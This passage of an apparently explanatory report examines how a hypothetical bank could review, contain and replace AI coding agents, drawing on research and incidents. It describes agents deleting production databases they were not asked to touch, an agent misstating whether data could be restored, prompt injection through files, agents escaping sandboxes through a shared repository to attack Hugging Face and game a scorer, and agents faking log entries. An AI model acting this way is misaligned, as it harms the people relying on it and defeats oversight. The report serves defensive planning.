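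A steady share of reverted changes can hide a growing number, however. If Larkmoor reverts 2% of its changes, it reverts 20 a day now and would revert 40 a day after output doubles, and customers are affected by the number rather than the share. Developers also can't revert a faulty change until somebody notices the fault. The Easter fault would go unnoticed until Easter, and a security hole might go unnoticed until an attacker found it. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. When fewer people read the code, they may find fewer faults, so weaker review could itself keep the revert figure low. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

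Larkmoor could also trace each production incident to the change that caused it, even if that change was made a year earlier, and have specialists reread a random sample of changes that passed review months ago.

It is also unclear how much of the extra code reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

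Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Any value below 1 means the two complement each other, so more code adds little unless people also do more reviewing and releasing. Their data exclude the internal software of companies like banks. One release can also contain any number of changes, so 30% more releases may deliver well over 30% more code. In a bank, some of the shortfall would be a good thing, because reviewers who reject bad changes also reduce the number of releases. A bank that measures its developers by output should not count this as waste.

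### Security flaws in AI-written code

Estimates of how often AI writes insecure code vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Wessling's finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and Schreiber and Tippe's finding that 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI tools contained a detectable weakness. Neither finding includes a comparison with human-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares matched AI and human code from real projects and reports that the difference in security depends on the programming language. The AI code was structured like the human code and had more comments, so a reviewer could not judge it by its appearance.

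Agents copy flaws from the code around them, which is a more useful finding for banks. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with recent agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, agents wrote small web applications for 96 tasks, next to finished applications that they did not need. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, the share of results that were both working and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the neighbours were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

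The other experiment used real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory fault had once occurred and asked the agent to write a replacement. They used 20 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five agents, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

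Telling agents to be careful about bugs in existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ projects but did not close it. Telling them to follow the existing style widened the gap, and many companies routinely give their agents that instruction.

Twenty pairs is a small sample, and memory faults of this kind are rare in the Java that many banks use. Sun and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and people often copy old code too. But the experiment is well controlled, and the effect is too large to dismiss. At Larkmoor, one unfixed flaw in an old payment program can therefore turn up again in several new ones, so repairing old code before agents work on it helps control the new code.

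When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They missed about 30%, half of the 60% in the earlier illustration, even though the same model wrote and reviewed the code. An AI review is clearly worth running. But the researchers asked only about flawed code, so the figure doesn't account for false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to everything would score 100%.

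### A million lines in 11 days

Line-by-line review is unrealistic for some changes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one made in May 2026 to Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Bun's creator used a team of Claude agents to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the language Zig into another language, Rust. The work took 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. The translation added 1,009,272 lines. At 35 lines every 15 minutes, reading them would take about 7,200 hours, or 29 working days for all of Larkmoor's reviewers.

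Sumner read the agents' output for recurring problems, then fixed the process that generated the code instead of fixing the code by hand. One agent wrote each piece, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice.

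The tests provided stronger evidence. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and because the suite was written in a different language from Bun, it worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner merged the translation only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all since fixed. One involved a line that looked the same in both languages. Rust removes a certain kind of internal check from the released version of a program, and this check contained an instruction the program needed, so the program worked for its developers but failed once released. A bank could miss the same fault if it tests anything other than the exact version it releases.

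Sumner did not treat merging as releasing. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the translation on 17 June. In July the programmer Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version inside his own copy of Claude Code. It was a sensible staged release, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. But banks whose developers updated Claude Code in June were among the first users of a million lines that no person had fully read. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account comes from an interested party, though the code is public.)

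This approach suits a translation because the old program's output shows what the new one should produce. If Larkmoor moved its mortgage system out of an old language, it could run both versions for a month and compare every balance. A new product has no earlier version to compare against. Sumner also both directed the agents and merged their code himself, which Larkmoor's rules would forbid. Larkmoor's approver could not read the code either, and would have to base approval on the tests, the month of comparisons and the limits on the first release.

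### What supervisors expect

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, applies the same rules to code whether a person or a machine wrote it. In its *Orientierungshilfe KI* (December 2025), it also warns that AI-generated code may call AI functions the developer doesn't know about, which would turn an ordinary program into an AI system without anyone deciding to. BaFin suggests looking for such calls with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and says that deeper checks of whether people can follow the code give additional assurance. It also notes that AI assistants let departments outside IT build complex applications, and that the same requirements for skills and testing apply to them. Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* describes the document as help with applying DORA. The guidance creates no new law, but DORA's technical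 standards already require banks to test source code before it goes live.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued a letter on 21 May 2026, mostly about AI models that help attackers find software flaws. According to *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the department said that secure programming may include "additional testing and validation procedures, including human oversight", for AI-generated code before release. The letter imposes no new requirements, but Sidley connects it to Section 500.8 of the state's cybersecurity rules, which requires written procedures for secure development, and notes that the department has cited earlier letters in its enforcement settlements.

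Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) goes furthest on agents. Its July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an agent could put defective code into live systems by itself. It lists measures that banks "can consider", including checking AI-generated code for vulnerabilities before release, requiring approval for high-risk actions, and putting models, tools and the agents themselves under change management. OSFI traces insecure code to bad patterns in the training data, but the experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that a bank's own code is another source.

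BaFin's principle of applying the same checks to AI-written code is fair, since the bank is responsible for the code whoever writes it. But those checks give less assurance for AI-written code, because several of them rely on an author who can explain the work. None of the three supervisors settles who counts as the author, or whether an AI can serve as the second reviewer. New York mentions human oversight, but a person who approves 60 changes an hour without comment might meet that requirement. Australia's regulator has gone beyond advice and reported that AI-assisted development is straining release controls.

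### Matching the review to the risk

If Larkmoor can't spend 15 minutes reviewing every change, it can spend more time on some than others. Banks have long pre-approved routine changes, such as renewing a website's security certificate. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a formal version for code that agents write, in which fixed rules sort each task by four properties: whether it affects a "strategic" function (one for which regulators require human oversight, such as credit approval), how close it is to customers, whether the bank can reverse it without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is.

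| Tier | Kang's example | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Change the threshold for approving credit | Approves the approach before the agent writes any code, then authorises the release |
| 2 | Update the transfer screen in a banking app | Approves the release after the agent has written and tested the code |
| 3 | Add a field to an internal log | Steps in only if monitoring shows a problem |

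Kang's central estimate puts 10% of tasks in tier 1, 20% in tier 2 and 70% in tier 3. If Larkmoor's doubled output of 2,000 changes divided that way, people would review 600 of them. The same 250 hours would then allow 25 minutes for each review, more than the bank allows today.

The other 1,400 changes would go live every day without anyone reading them, so the sorting has to be right. Kang claims that raising any of a task's risks never lowers its tier, and that a task goes to tier 1 whenever its classification is uncertain. The published procedure ensures neither, because it applies its rules in order and stops at the first match. A task that directly affects customers goes to tier 2 before the procedure checks how certain the classification is or whether the code feeds a strategic function.

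At Larkmoor, for example, an internal reporting tool and a screen in the customers' app both connect directly to the program that approves transfers. If neither is labelled strategic, the reporting tool goes to tier 1 because of that connection, while the customers' screen goes to tier 2 and gets less oversight because it is closer to customers.

The procedure has another gap at the bottom of the scale. Kang describes tier 3 as being for tasks whose risks are all low, but reversibility and personal data count only for tasks that affect customers indirectly. A script that permanently deletes old customer records from an internal archive could therefore run in tier 3, with no human approval.

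Both faults are fairly easy to fix. Larkmoor could apply every rule to every task and use the strictest resulting tier. It could also add a rule that irreversible changes and personal data always need a person. More tasks would then fall into tiers 1 and 2, which would use up some of the 25 minutes.

Kang also estimates that the scheme preserves 84% to 97% of the agents' speed, with a central estimate of 91%. This is an average of the speeds Kang assumes for each tier, weighted by the assumed share of tasks in each, and Kang acknowledges having no data from a working deployment. For a payments team with 30% of its tasks in tier 1, 40% in tier 2 and 30% in tier 3, the same assumed speeds give about 80%.

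A bank can move a type of task to a lower tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if few reviewers have rejected such changes and the compliance department agrees. But 20 clean releases show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%, according to the formula for tests without failures.

Kang anticipates that reviewers will tire, and suggests tracking how long they spend on reviews and how often they alter what the agent wrote. Larkmoor could also check how it sorts changes into tiers by having people read a random 5% of tier 3 changes. At 15 minutes each, reading these 70 changes a day would take 17.5 hours, and it would let the bank estimate how often a change that needed a reviewer was released without one.

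## Controlling what a coding agent can access and do

A coding agent runs commands while it works, before anyone reviews its code, so a bank can control those commands only by limiting what the agent can access. The bank's usual supplier controls help little here because they are designed for a different kind of supplier.

### A supplier that works inside the bank

Supplier controls suit a vendor that works from outside the bank, through a connection the bank has defined. Suppose engineers from Larkmoor's card system supplier sometimes log in to repair the system. They use accounts that Larkmoor created and a gateway that connects only to the card system. Larkmoor can list the accounts, check what the engineers did and remove all their access when the contract ends.

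A coding agent works inside Larkmoor's systems, often under a developer's own account, so those systems record its commands as the developer's. The bank has no vendor account to review, and the only connection it approved is the one that sends requests to the tool vendor.

The agent is therefore more like an insider than a supplier. Banks have controls for insiders, but many are designed for a person who has passed a background check and wants to keep the job. Developers also tend to have far more access than they use. A developer who could delete a payments database has no reason to try while correcting a holiday calendar. An agent that hits an error may try whatever its account allows, so a permission that was harmless for ten years can become dangerous even if nobody changes it.

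### How an agent can cause harm

Excessive permissions can lead to serious damage even without an attacker. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

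The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The token was long-lived and covered the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. The agent deleted the database without being told to, as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

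Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the agent used the interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to that interface. According to Abdelwahab, the backups looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway kept separate copies for disaster recovery.

The token should have had narrower permissions, and the lack of a delay before deletion made the mistake worse. Due diligence on Cursor would not have revealed either problem, because the token belonged to PocketOS and the deletion rule was Railway's.

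An agent may also be wrong about the damage it has done. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, then told him that he could not restore it. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

An attacker can also cause harm without accessing the bank's network. A model receives the developer's request and the contents of files as one long text, so it cannot reliably tell a genuine instruction from one hidden in a file or web page. At Larkmoor, the hidden text could arrive in an outside software component or in a customer's complaint attached to a ticket. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin about its own coding tools, Amazon's cloud company AWS acknowledged that some commands involving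 a malicious file could run without a person confirming them.

The following June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw that could make commands run automatically when a developer opened a malicious project. AWS states that the developer first had to choose to trust the project, while SC Media reports that the commands ran without consent and could expose the developer's active cloud credentials. A trust prompt is weak protection in any case, because developers usually open a project to work on it. A flaw in a supplier's editor extension could therefore give an attacker access to the bank's own cloud systems.

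The extension itself can also be malicious. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes how an attacker used a token with too many permissions to put malicious code into the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Customers lost nothing, because a syntax error stopped the code from running. The vendor needed a token with fewer permissions and a check on what went into the release. Larkmoor's reviewers could not have caught the problem, since they read the bank's code and not the extension's, but holding back each update for a week might have helped.

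GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that a poisoned editor extension compromised an employee's device in May 2026. The attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 internal code repositories, which GitHub said was consistent with its findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension as an altered version of Nx Console. Nx Console is an ordinary developer tool, not an AI agent, but many coding agents are also installed on laptops as extensions.

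GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories, though some of the internal ones held excerpts from support conversations. It replaced its most important credentials within about a day, and later replaced the key it uses to sign its server software. Customers who run that software themselves had to install the new key. GitHub does not name a missing control. A list of approved extension versions would probably have blocked this one, and narrower access might have prevented one device from giving access to thousands of repositories.

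### Accounts and credentials

In its July 2026 bulletin, OSFI warns that shared or inherited credentials undermine accountability, and suggests giving each agent a unique non-human identity, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Larkmoor could then tell the agent's commands from the developer's and block the agent without locking the developer out. But a separate account doesn't limit what the agent can access if it runs on a laptop that also stores the developer's passwords. PocketOS's agent used a token it found, which a separate account would not have prevented.

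Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. It would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but banks may find it hard to apply. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access system had no process for fitting permissions to an agent's task, so the agents got general service accounts with far more access than they needed. Access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify by a job role. This is one deployment outside software development, but a bank that also assigns access by job role would have the same difficulty with a coding agent.

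An agent with minimal permissions can still do its permitted work badly. It can also combine permissions that are harmless separately, a risk OSFI calls tool chaining. For example, an agent that may read customer records for one task and send web requests for another can send the records out of the bank. Larkmoor therefore has to judge an agent's permissions together, which is harder than approving them one at a time.

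OSFI also suggests "just-in-time" access, which the bank grants when a task starts, with credentials that soon expire. If PocketOS's token had lasted only an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But an agent could still misuse a token within that hour, since a deletion takes much less time.

### Allowed tools and human approval

A gateway between the agent and the bank's systems can hold a list of allowed tools and refuse all other requests. An agent might be able to search code and run tests but not send email. Abdelwahab recommends a connection to Railway that offers only predefined tools. An agent can still use an allowed tool for the wrong purpose, so his claim that an agent cannot go rogue through this connection is too strong. The PocketOS agent also bypassed Railway's safer routes, so a list works only if the agent has no other way into the bank's systems.

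General-purpose tools weaken the list further. If Larkmoor lets the agent both write and run tests, the agent can put almost any command in a test and run it. The bank has to limit what the test program can reach and cannot assume the program is safe because its name sounds harmless.

Human approval can stop a destructive command before it runs, but only if the person reads the command. Suppose Larkmoor's agent works on 500 changes a day and runs 40 commands for each. At ten seconds per command, approving all 20,000 would take about 56 hours of developers' time a day, and most people would soon click "yes" without looking. If only 1% of commands needed approval, developers would share 200 decisions a day and could spend a few minutes on each.

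If Larkmoor requires approval only for high-impact actions, as OSFI suggests, it will miss any dangerous command it has classed as routine. The approver should see the exact command and the system it affects, not only the agent's description. The system that carries out the command should also enforce the approval, because the agent may not follow an instruction to ask first.

### Isolated workspaces and the Hugging Face intrusion

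An isolated workspace, or sandbox, is a separate virtual computer with a copy of the code and no access to live systems. If the agent deletes everything in it, the bank can start a new one. A sandbox would have kept PocketOS's token out of the agent's reach, and it is probably the most useful control on this list. But few sandboxes are completely closed, because modern programs depend on components that other people wrote. An agent usually needs a connection to a package repository, a service that stores them.

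In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used such a connection to get out of their sandboxes. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happened next.

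The agents could install software from Artifactory, a repository they all shared that was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent with an impossible task left messages in the repository, and other agents found them. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

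The repository also had internet access so that it could download packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used it to send other requests. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, along with previously unknown software flaws, to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data.

No outsider directed any of this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

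Larkmoor could easily build the same weakness. Its agents might each have a sandbox but share a package repository, a test database and a code platform. Any service that one agent can write to and another can read from is a possible channel between them. The bank could make the package repository download-only for agents and give the payments team a separate copy. It should also test whether the repository will forward requests to other addresses, since blocking the agent's own internet access does not prevent that.

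OpenAI was also slow to understand the warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. They rebuilt the repository, which happened to erase the board, but agents had created another by 8 July. The security alert that led OpenAI to the wider activity came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

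The case is an imperfect guide for banks. These agents had hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, and an agent correcting a holiday calendar has much less reason to look for a way out of its sandbox. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and judging OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Any sandbox that holds only because the agent inside is not very capable will then need replacing.

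### Logs that an agent cannot alter

A bank can use logs to find out what an agent did and to trigger an alert while the agent is still working. Logs alone don't prevent anything, and their entries may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones.

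Larkmoor should therefore keep a second record, generated by the systems that receive the agent's commands and stored where the agent cannot access it. If the agent's transcript lists a test run but the database log shows a deletion, the bank can rely on the database log.

A complete log can be useless if nobody can connect its entries. The credit company that Guda and colleagues describe had records of its agents' actions, but staff could not trace them to particular decisions. Larkmoor could attach the ticket number to the agent's account for each task, so that every system records the number with every command. It would also need software to look for unusual activity, because nobody will read 20,000 entries a day. OSFI suggests sending agents' activity data to the bank's existing security monitoring, which could then block access or isolate a system automatically.

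### A shutdown that works

US examiners now ask banks about kill switches, but OSFI does not list them by name. The closest controls it lists are automatic blocking and isolation, along with manual fallbacks that keep the work going.

Closing the agent's window on a laptop may not stop everything it started. A test may still be running, a scheduled task may be waiting, or a second agent may be working in the vendor's cloud. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had set up small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had stopped. To shut an agent down fully, Larkmoor has to cancel its credentials, stop its sandbox and any background programs, and block its connection to the vendor. If the agent uses a developer's account, cancelling the credentials also locks out the developer, who may be best able to repair the damage.

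Someone on duty overnight also needs the authority to stop an agent. Guda and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing a high-risk AI system to be able to halt it. A coding agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but the rule is sensible for one that can affect payments. Larkmoor could rehearse by starting a harmless agent with several background jobs, asking the night staff to stop it, and timing how long the last job keeps running.

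Even a fast shutdown cannot reverse an action the agent has completed. Railway's deletion finished before anyone could have stopped it, so its new 48-hour delay is more useful in such a case.

### How banks responded to the intrusion

In *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, Crosman (2026) wrote in July that the breach had not directly affected the financial industry but was a warning to banks that use agents. By November, several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents, and several had set up internal teams to examine their systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

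The banks were separating agents from critical systems, restricting agents' credentials and managing agents' access through the programmes used for employees. They were also isolating test environments from daily operations and preparing to keep working if they had to shut an agent down. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, in some cases only one, so it is unclear how many banks had taken all these steps. One source said the intrusion had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models.

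Most of these measures resemble what OSFI suggested in July, but its bulletin does not mention one of them, a limit on how long an agent may keep working. Evidence from the intrusion supports such a limit. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main cause, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had solved. An agent that has spent two hours on a small bug may lack something it needs. Larkmoor would do better to stop it and return the ticket to a developer than to let it keep looking for another way.

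### What Larkmoor's agent needs to fix one bug

Larkmoor's agent needs little access to correct the standing-order fault. The developer who asks for the fix may have access to everything in this table, but the agent gets its own account for the task, and that account expires after two hours.

| What the agent might use | Larkmoor's decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and tests for standing orders and the holiday calendar | May read them, and edit a separate copy | The task requires it, and the bank can discard the copy |
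| Test database with invented customers | May read and change it | The bank can rebuild it in minutes |
| Package repository | May download approved components only | An agent that can write there could leave messages or alter a component |
| Code review system | May submit a change | A second developer still has to approve it |
| Live payments database | Refused | Invented payments can reproduce the fault |
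| The developer's passwords, keys and email | Refused | They would give the agent all of the developer's access |
| The open web | Refused | Pages can contain hidden instructions, and requests can carry code out |
| Release system | Refused | Whoever makes a change may not release it |
| The agent's own permissions, logs and time limit | Refused | An agent that can change them has no real limits |

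The agent could still misunderstand "previous working day", but these limits would keep the mistake in a copy of the code until someone had reviewed it. They would also contain most of the damage if a ticket included hidden instructions. A compromised extension on the developer's laptop runs outside the sandbox and can use the developer's own access, so Larkmoor also has to control which extensions its developers install.

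These refusals make more work for people. The official list of public holidays is on the web, which the agent can't reach, so a person has to add it to the code store. If the fault appeared only for customers with an unusual payment history, invented data might not reproduce it. A developer would then have to study the live records and build a matching test case without real names or account numbers. This could take a morning, and a developer with a deadline will be tempted to let the agent look at the live database just once.

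Larkmoor can allow exceptions if someone outside the team approves them and they expire with the task. Otherwise they accumulate. If each of 40 teams added one permanent exception a month, the bank would have 480 after a year, and few people would remember what most of them were for. OSFI suggests periodic recertification, in which the bank confirms that each permission is still necessary. For agents, Larkmoor could let each permission lapse unless its owner asks to keep it and gives a reason.

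## Dependence on a few AI suppliers, outages and exit plans

Larkmoor can switch off its coding agent at any time, but it could also lose access to the agent if the tool vendor went bankrupt, the model supplier had an outage, or a government restricted the model. A bank prepares for this with an exit plan, which is a tested way to leave a supplier without stopping the activity that the supplier supports.

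### What an exit plan contains

DORA requires a bank to have an exit plan for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. The bank must identify alternatives, describe how it would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test and review the plan periodically. The European Banking Authority issued new guidelines on third-party risk in September 2026, but they cover services other than technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), so DORA still governs a coding tool.

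Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, for example after the supplier becomes insolvent. In a planned exit, the old supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves, for a period set in the contract's termination clauses. An insolvent supplier may have no staff left to honour those clauses, so Larkmoor's exit plan has to work without the supplier's help.

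| Part of the plan | Larkmoor's version |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | An outage of more than two working days, notice of withdrawal, a legal ban, or test results below a set limit |
| Who decides | The head of engineering, or a named deputy |
| Fallback for the first days | Developers write code by hand, and the payments team uses a second tool |
| Permanent replacement | An agent that the bank has already validated, running on another supplier's model |
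| What to keep | Instruction files, test tasks with past results, and a record of which changes the agent wrote |
| What to close | The agent's accounts, credentials, editor extensions and network connections |

The easiest way to test the plan is a desk exercise, in which the people named in it talk through a hypothetical failure. This might reveal that the deputy has left the bank, but not that the second tool can't connect to the code store. To find that out, Larkmoor has to run the second tool on real tickets. The most demanding test is to block the main agent for one team, without warning, for two or three days. OSFI suggests testing AI failures and outages, setting up manual fallbacks and including suppliers' own contingency plans in the exercises. Banks do not always test this thoroughly, and Australia's regulator has found exit plans that nobody had tested.

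### Losing the tool for a day

If the agent writes half of Larkmoor's 1,000 daily changes, a one-day outage delays up to 500 of them. For most teams this is only an inconvenience, so the tool has a low criticality score.

An outage of the coding tool is more serious if live systems fail on the same day. If the tool vendor and Larkmoor's payment service run in the same cloud region, an outage there could stop payments and remove the agent that developers normally use to find faults. Larkmoor therefore needs people who can repair each critical program without the agent, and a rollback procedure that does not use it.

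An outage can also stop work that people do by hand. If the bank's release program requires an AI review before it accepts any change, it will block every change when the AI reviewer fails, including emergency repairs. Larkmoor could let a second human reviewer replace the AI reviewer during an outage, and record each time this happens.

### Losing it for good

Losing a supplier permanently creates more work. If Larkmoor loses only the model, it may be able to select another in the same tool. If it loses the tool vendor, it has to replace the model, the software around it and the connections to its own systems.

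The instruction files need rewriting because developers wrote them to correct the behavior of a particular model. A warning that stopped the old model from editing too many files might make a new one edit too few to finish the task. The bank also has to reconnect the agent to its ticket system, package repository, code review and logs, and set up the agent's permissions again. Many tools now use a common protocol for these connections, which shortens the work.

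Suppose each of 40 teams needs two days to rewrite its instructions, and engineers need ten days for each of six connections. That is 140 working days, which is not much for a bank with 2,000 developers. Validation could delay the switch for longer. If it lasts three months, or about 62 working days, the bank must do without roughly 31,000 changes that the agent would have written, write them by hand, or use a tool it has not approved. The bank can avoid this choice by validating a second agent in advance and retesting that agent whenever it changes.

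Larkmoor should also store the old agent's result on every test task, because it can't run that agent again after a sudden exit. Without those results, it can't use the task-by-task comparison, which needs far fewer tasks.

Code written by a vendor's agent stays in use after the bank leaves the vendor, and somebody has to maintain it. At 500 changes a day, Larkmoor adds 125,000 agent-written changes a year, and the developer who prompted a change may never have fully understood it. Another agent can read the code and explain much of it, so the problem is worst when no agent is available. Larkmoor could name two people for each critical program and ask them once a year to find and fix a planted fault without an agent. If they can't, the bank depends on its agent more than the criticality score suggests.

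### Two tools that fail together

A second tool protects the bank only if it keeps working when the other one stops. Suppose Larkmoor buys two tools, and each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year. If every failure comes from one model service that both tools use, they always fail together, and Larkmoor has no tool for the full 44 hours.

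Most pairs of tools fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of the year when the common service is down, and q the chance that either tool has a fault of its own while the common service is working. The share of the year with both tools down is then:

c + (1 − c) × q²

| Share of each tool's downtime caused by the common service | Both tools down, per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13 minutes |
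| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| All | 44 hours |

Even a small shared source of outages removes most of the benefit of having a second tool. If the shared service causes a tenth of each tool's downtime, the bank loses both tools at once for about 20 times as long as it would if their outages were independent.

Before it buys the second tool, Larkmoor has to ask which models and cloud hosts each vendor uses, and whether either vendor has a backup. The answers can change after an update, so the bank should ask again every year. Even if the two vendors use different suppliers, an outage at one supplier can still affect the other. When a large model service fails, many of its customers will turn to a competitor at once, and the competitor may slow down or refuse requests. A contract for reserved capacity would help, but the bank would pay for capacity it rarely uses.

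### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A bank can also lose access to a model that still works. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes its models from the military's supply chain. The dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government refused any restrictions.

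The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California found in August that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a federal purchasing law allowed the defence secretary to blacklist the company immediately on urgent national security grounds, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

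On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the September ruling stands.

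The designation does not forbid a bank to use Claude, and the Pentagon did not base it on a finding that Claude writes bad code, so Larkmoor can keep its agent. A bank that has its own contracts with the Pentagon would need legal advice on whether it must keep Claude out of that work. The designation could also affect other banks indirectly, because a tool vendor that wants military customers might drop Claude from its product for all its customers.

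The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every company that hosts a model for its customers has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to other suppliers. Larkmoor's exit plan should therefore cover a case where a model becomes unavailable without notice and for reasons the bank could not have discovered in due diligence.

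### Restricted and foreign models

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. These organisations could use it to secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). A bank outside the programme could not buy access to the model.

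The restriction on this class of model was short, and no bank lost a tool it already had. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). But a bank can't assume it will get its supplier's next model, or that the model it pays for will answer every request. If Larkmoor asks its agent to look for security holes in the payment system, a weaker model might do the work, so the bank's tests should include such requests.

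Governments may also want a say in model releases. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, Johnson, who heads the Consumer Bankers Association, describes reports that the White House had reconsidered an order allowing agencies to review powerful models before release. Johnson also asks what a bank should do when an AI provider has an outage or becomes hard to replace.

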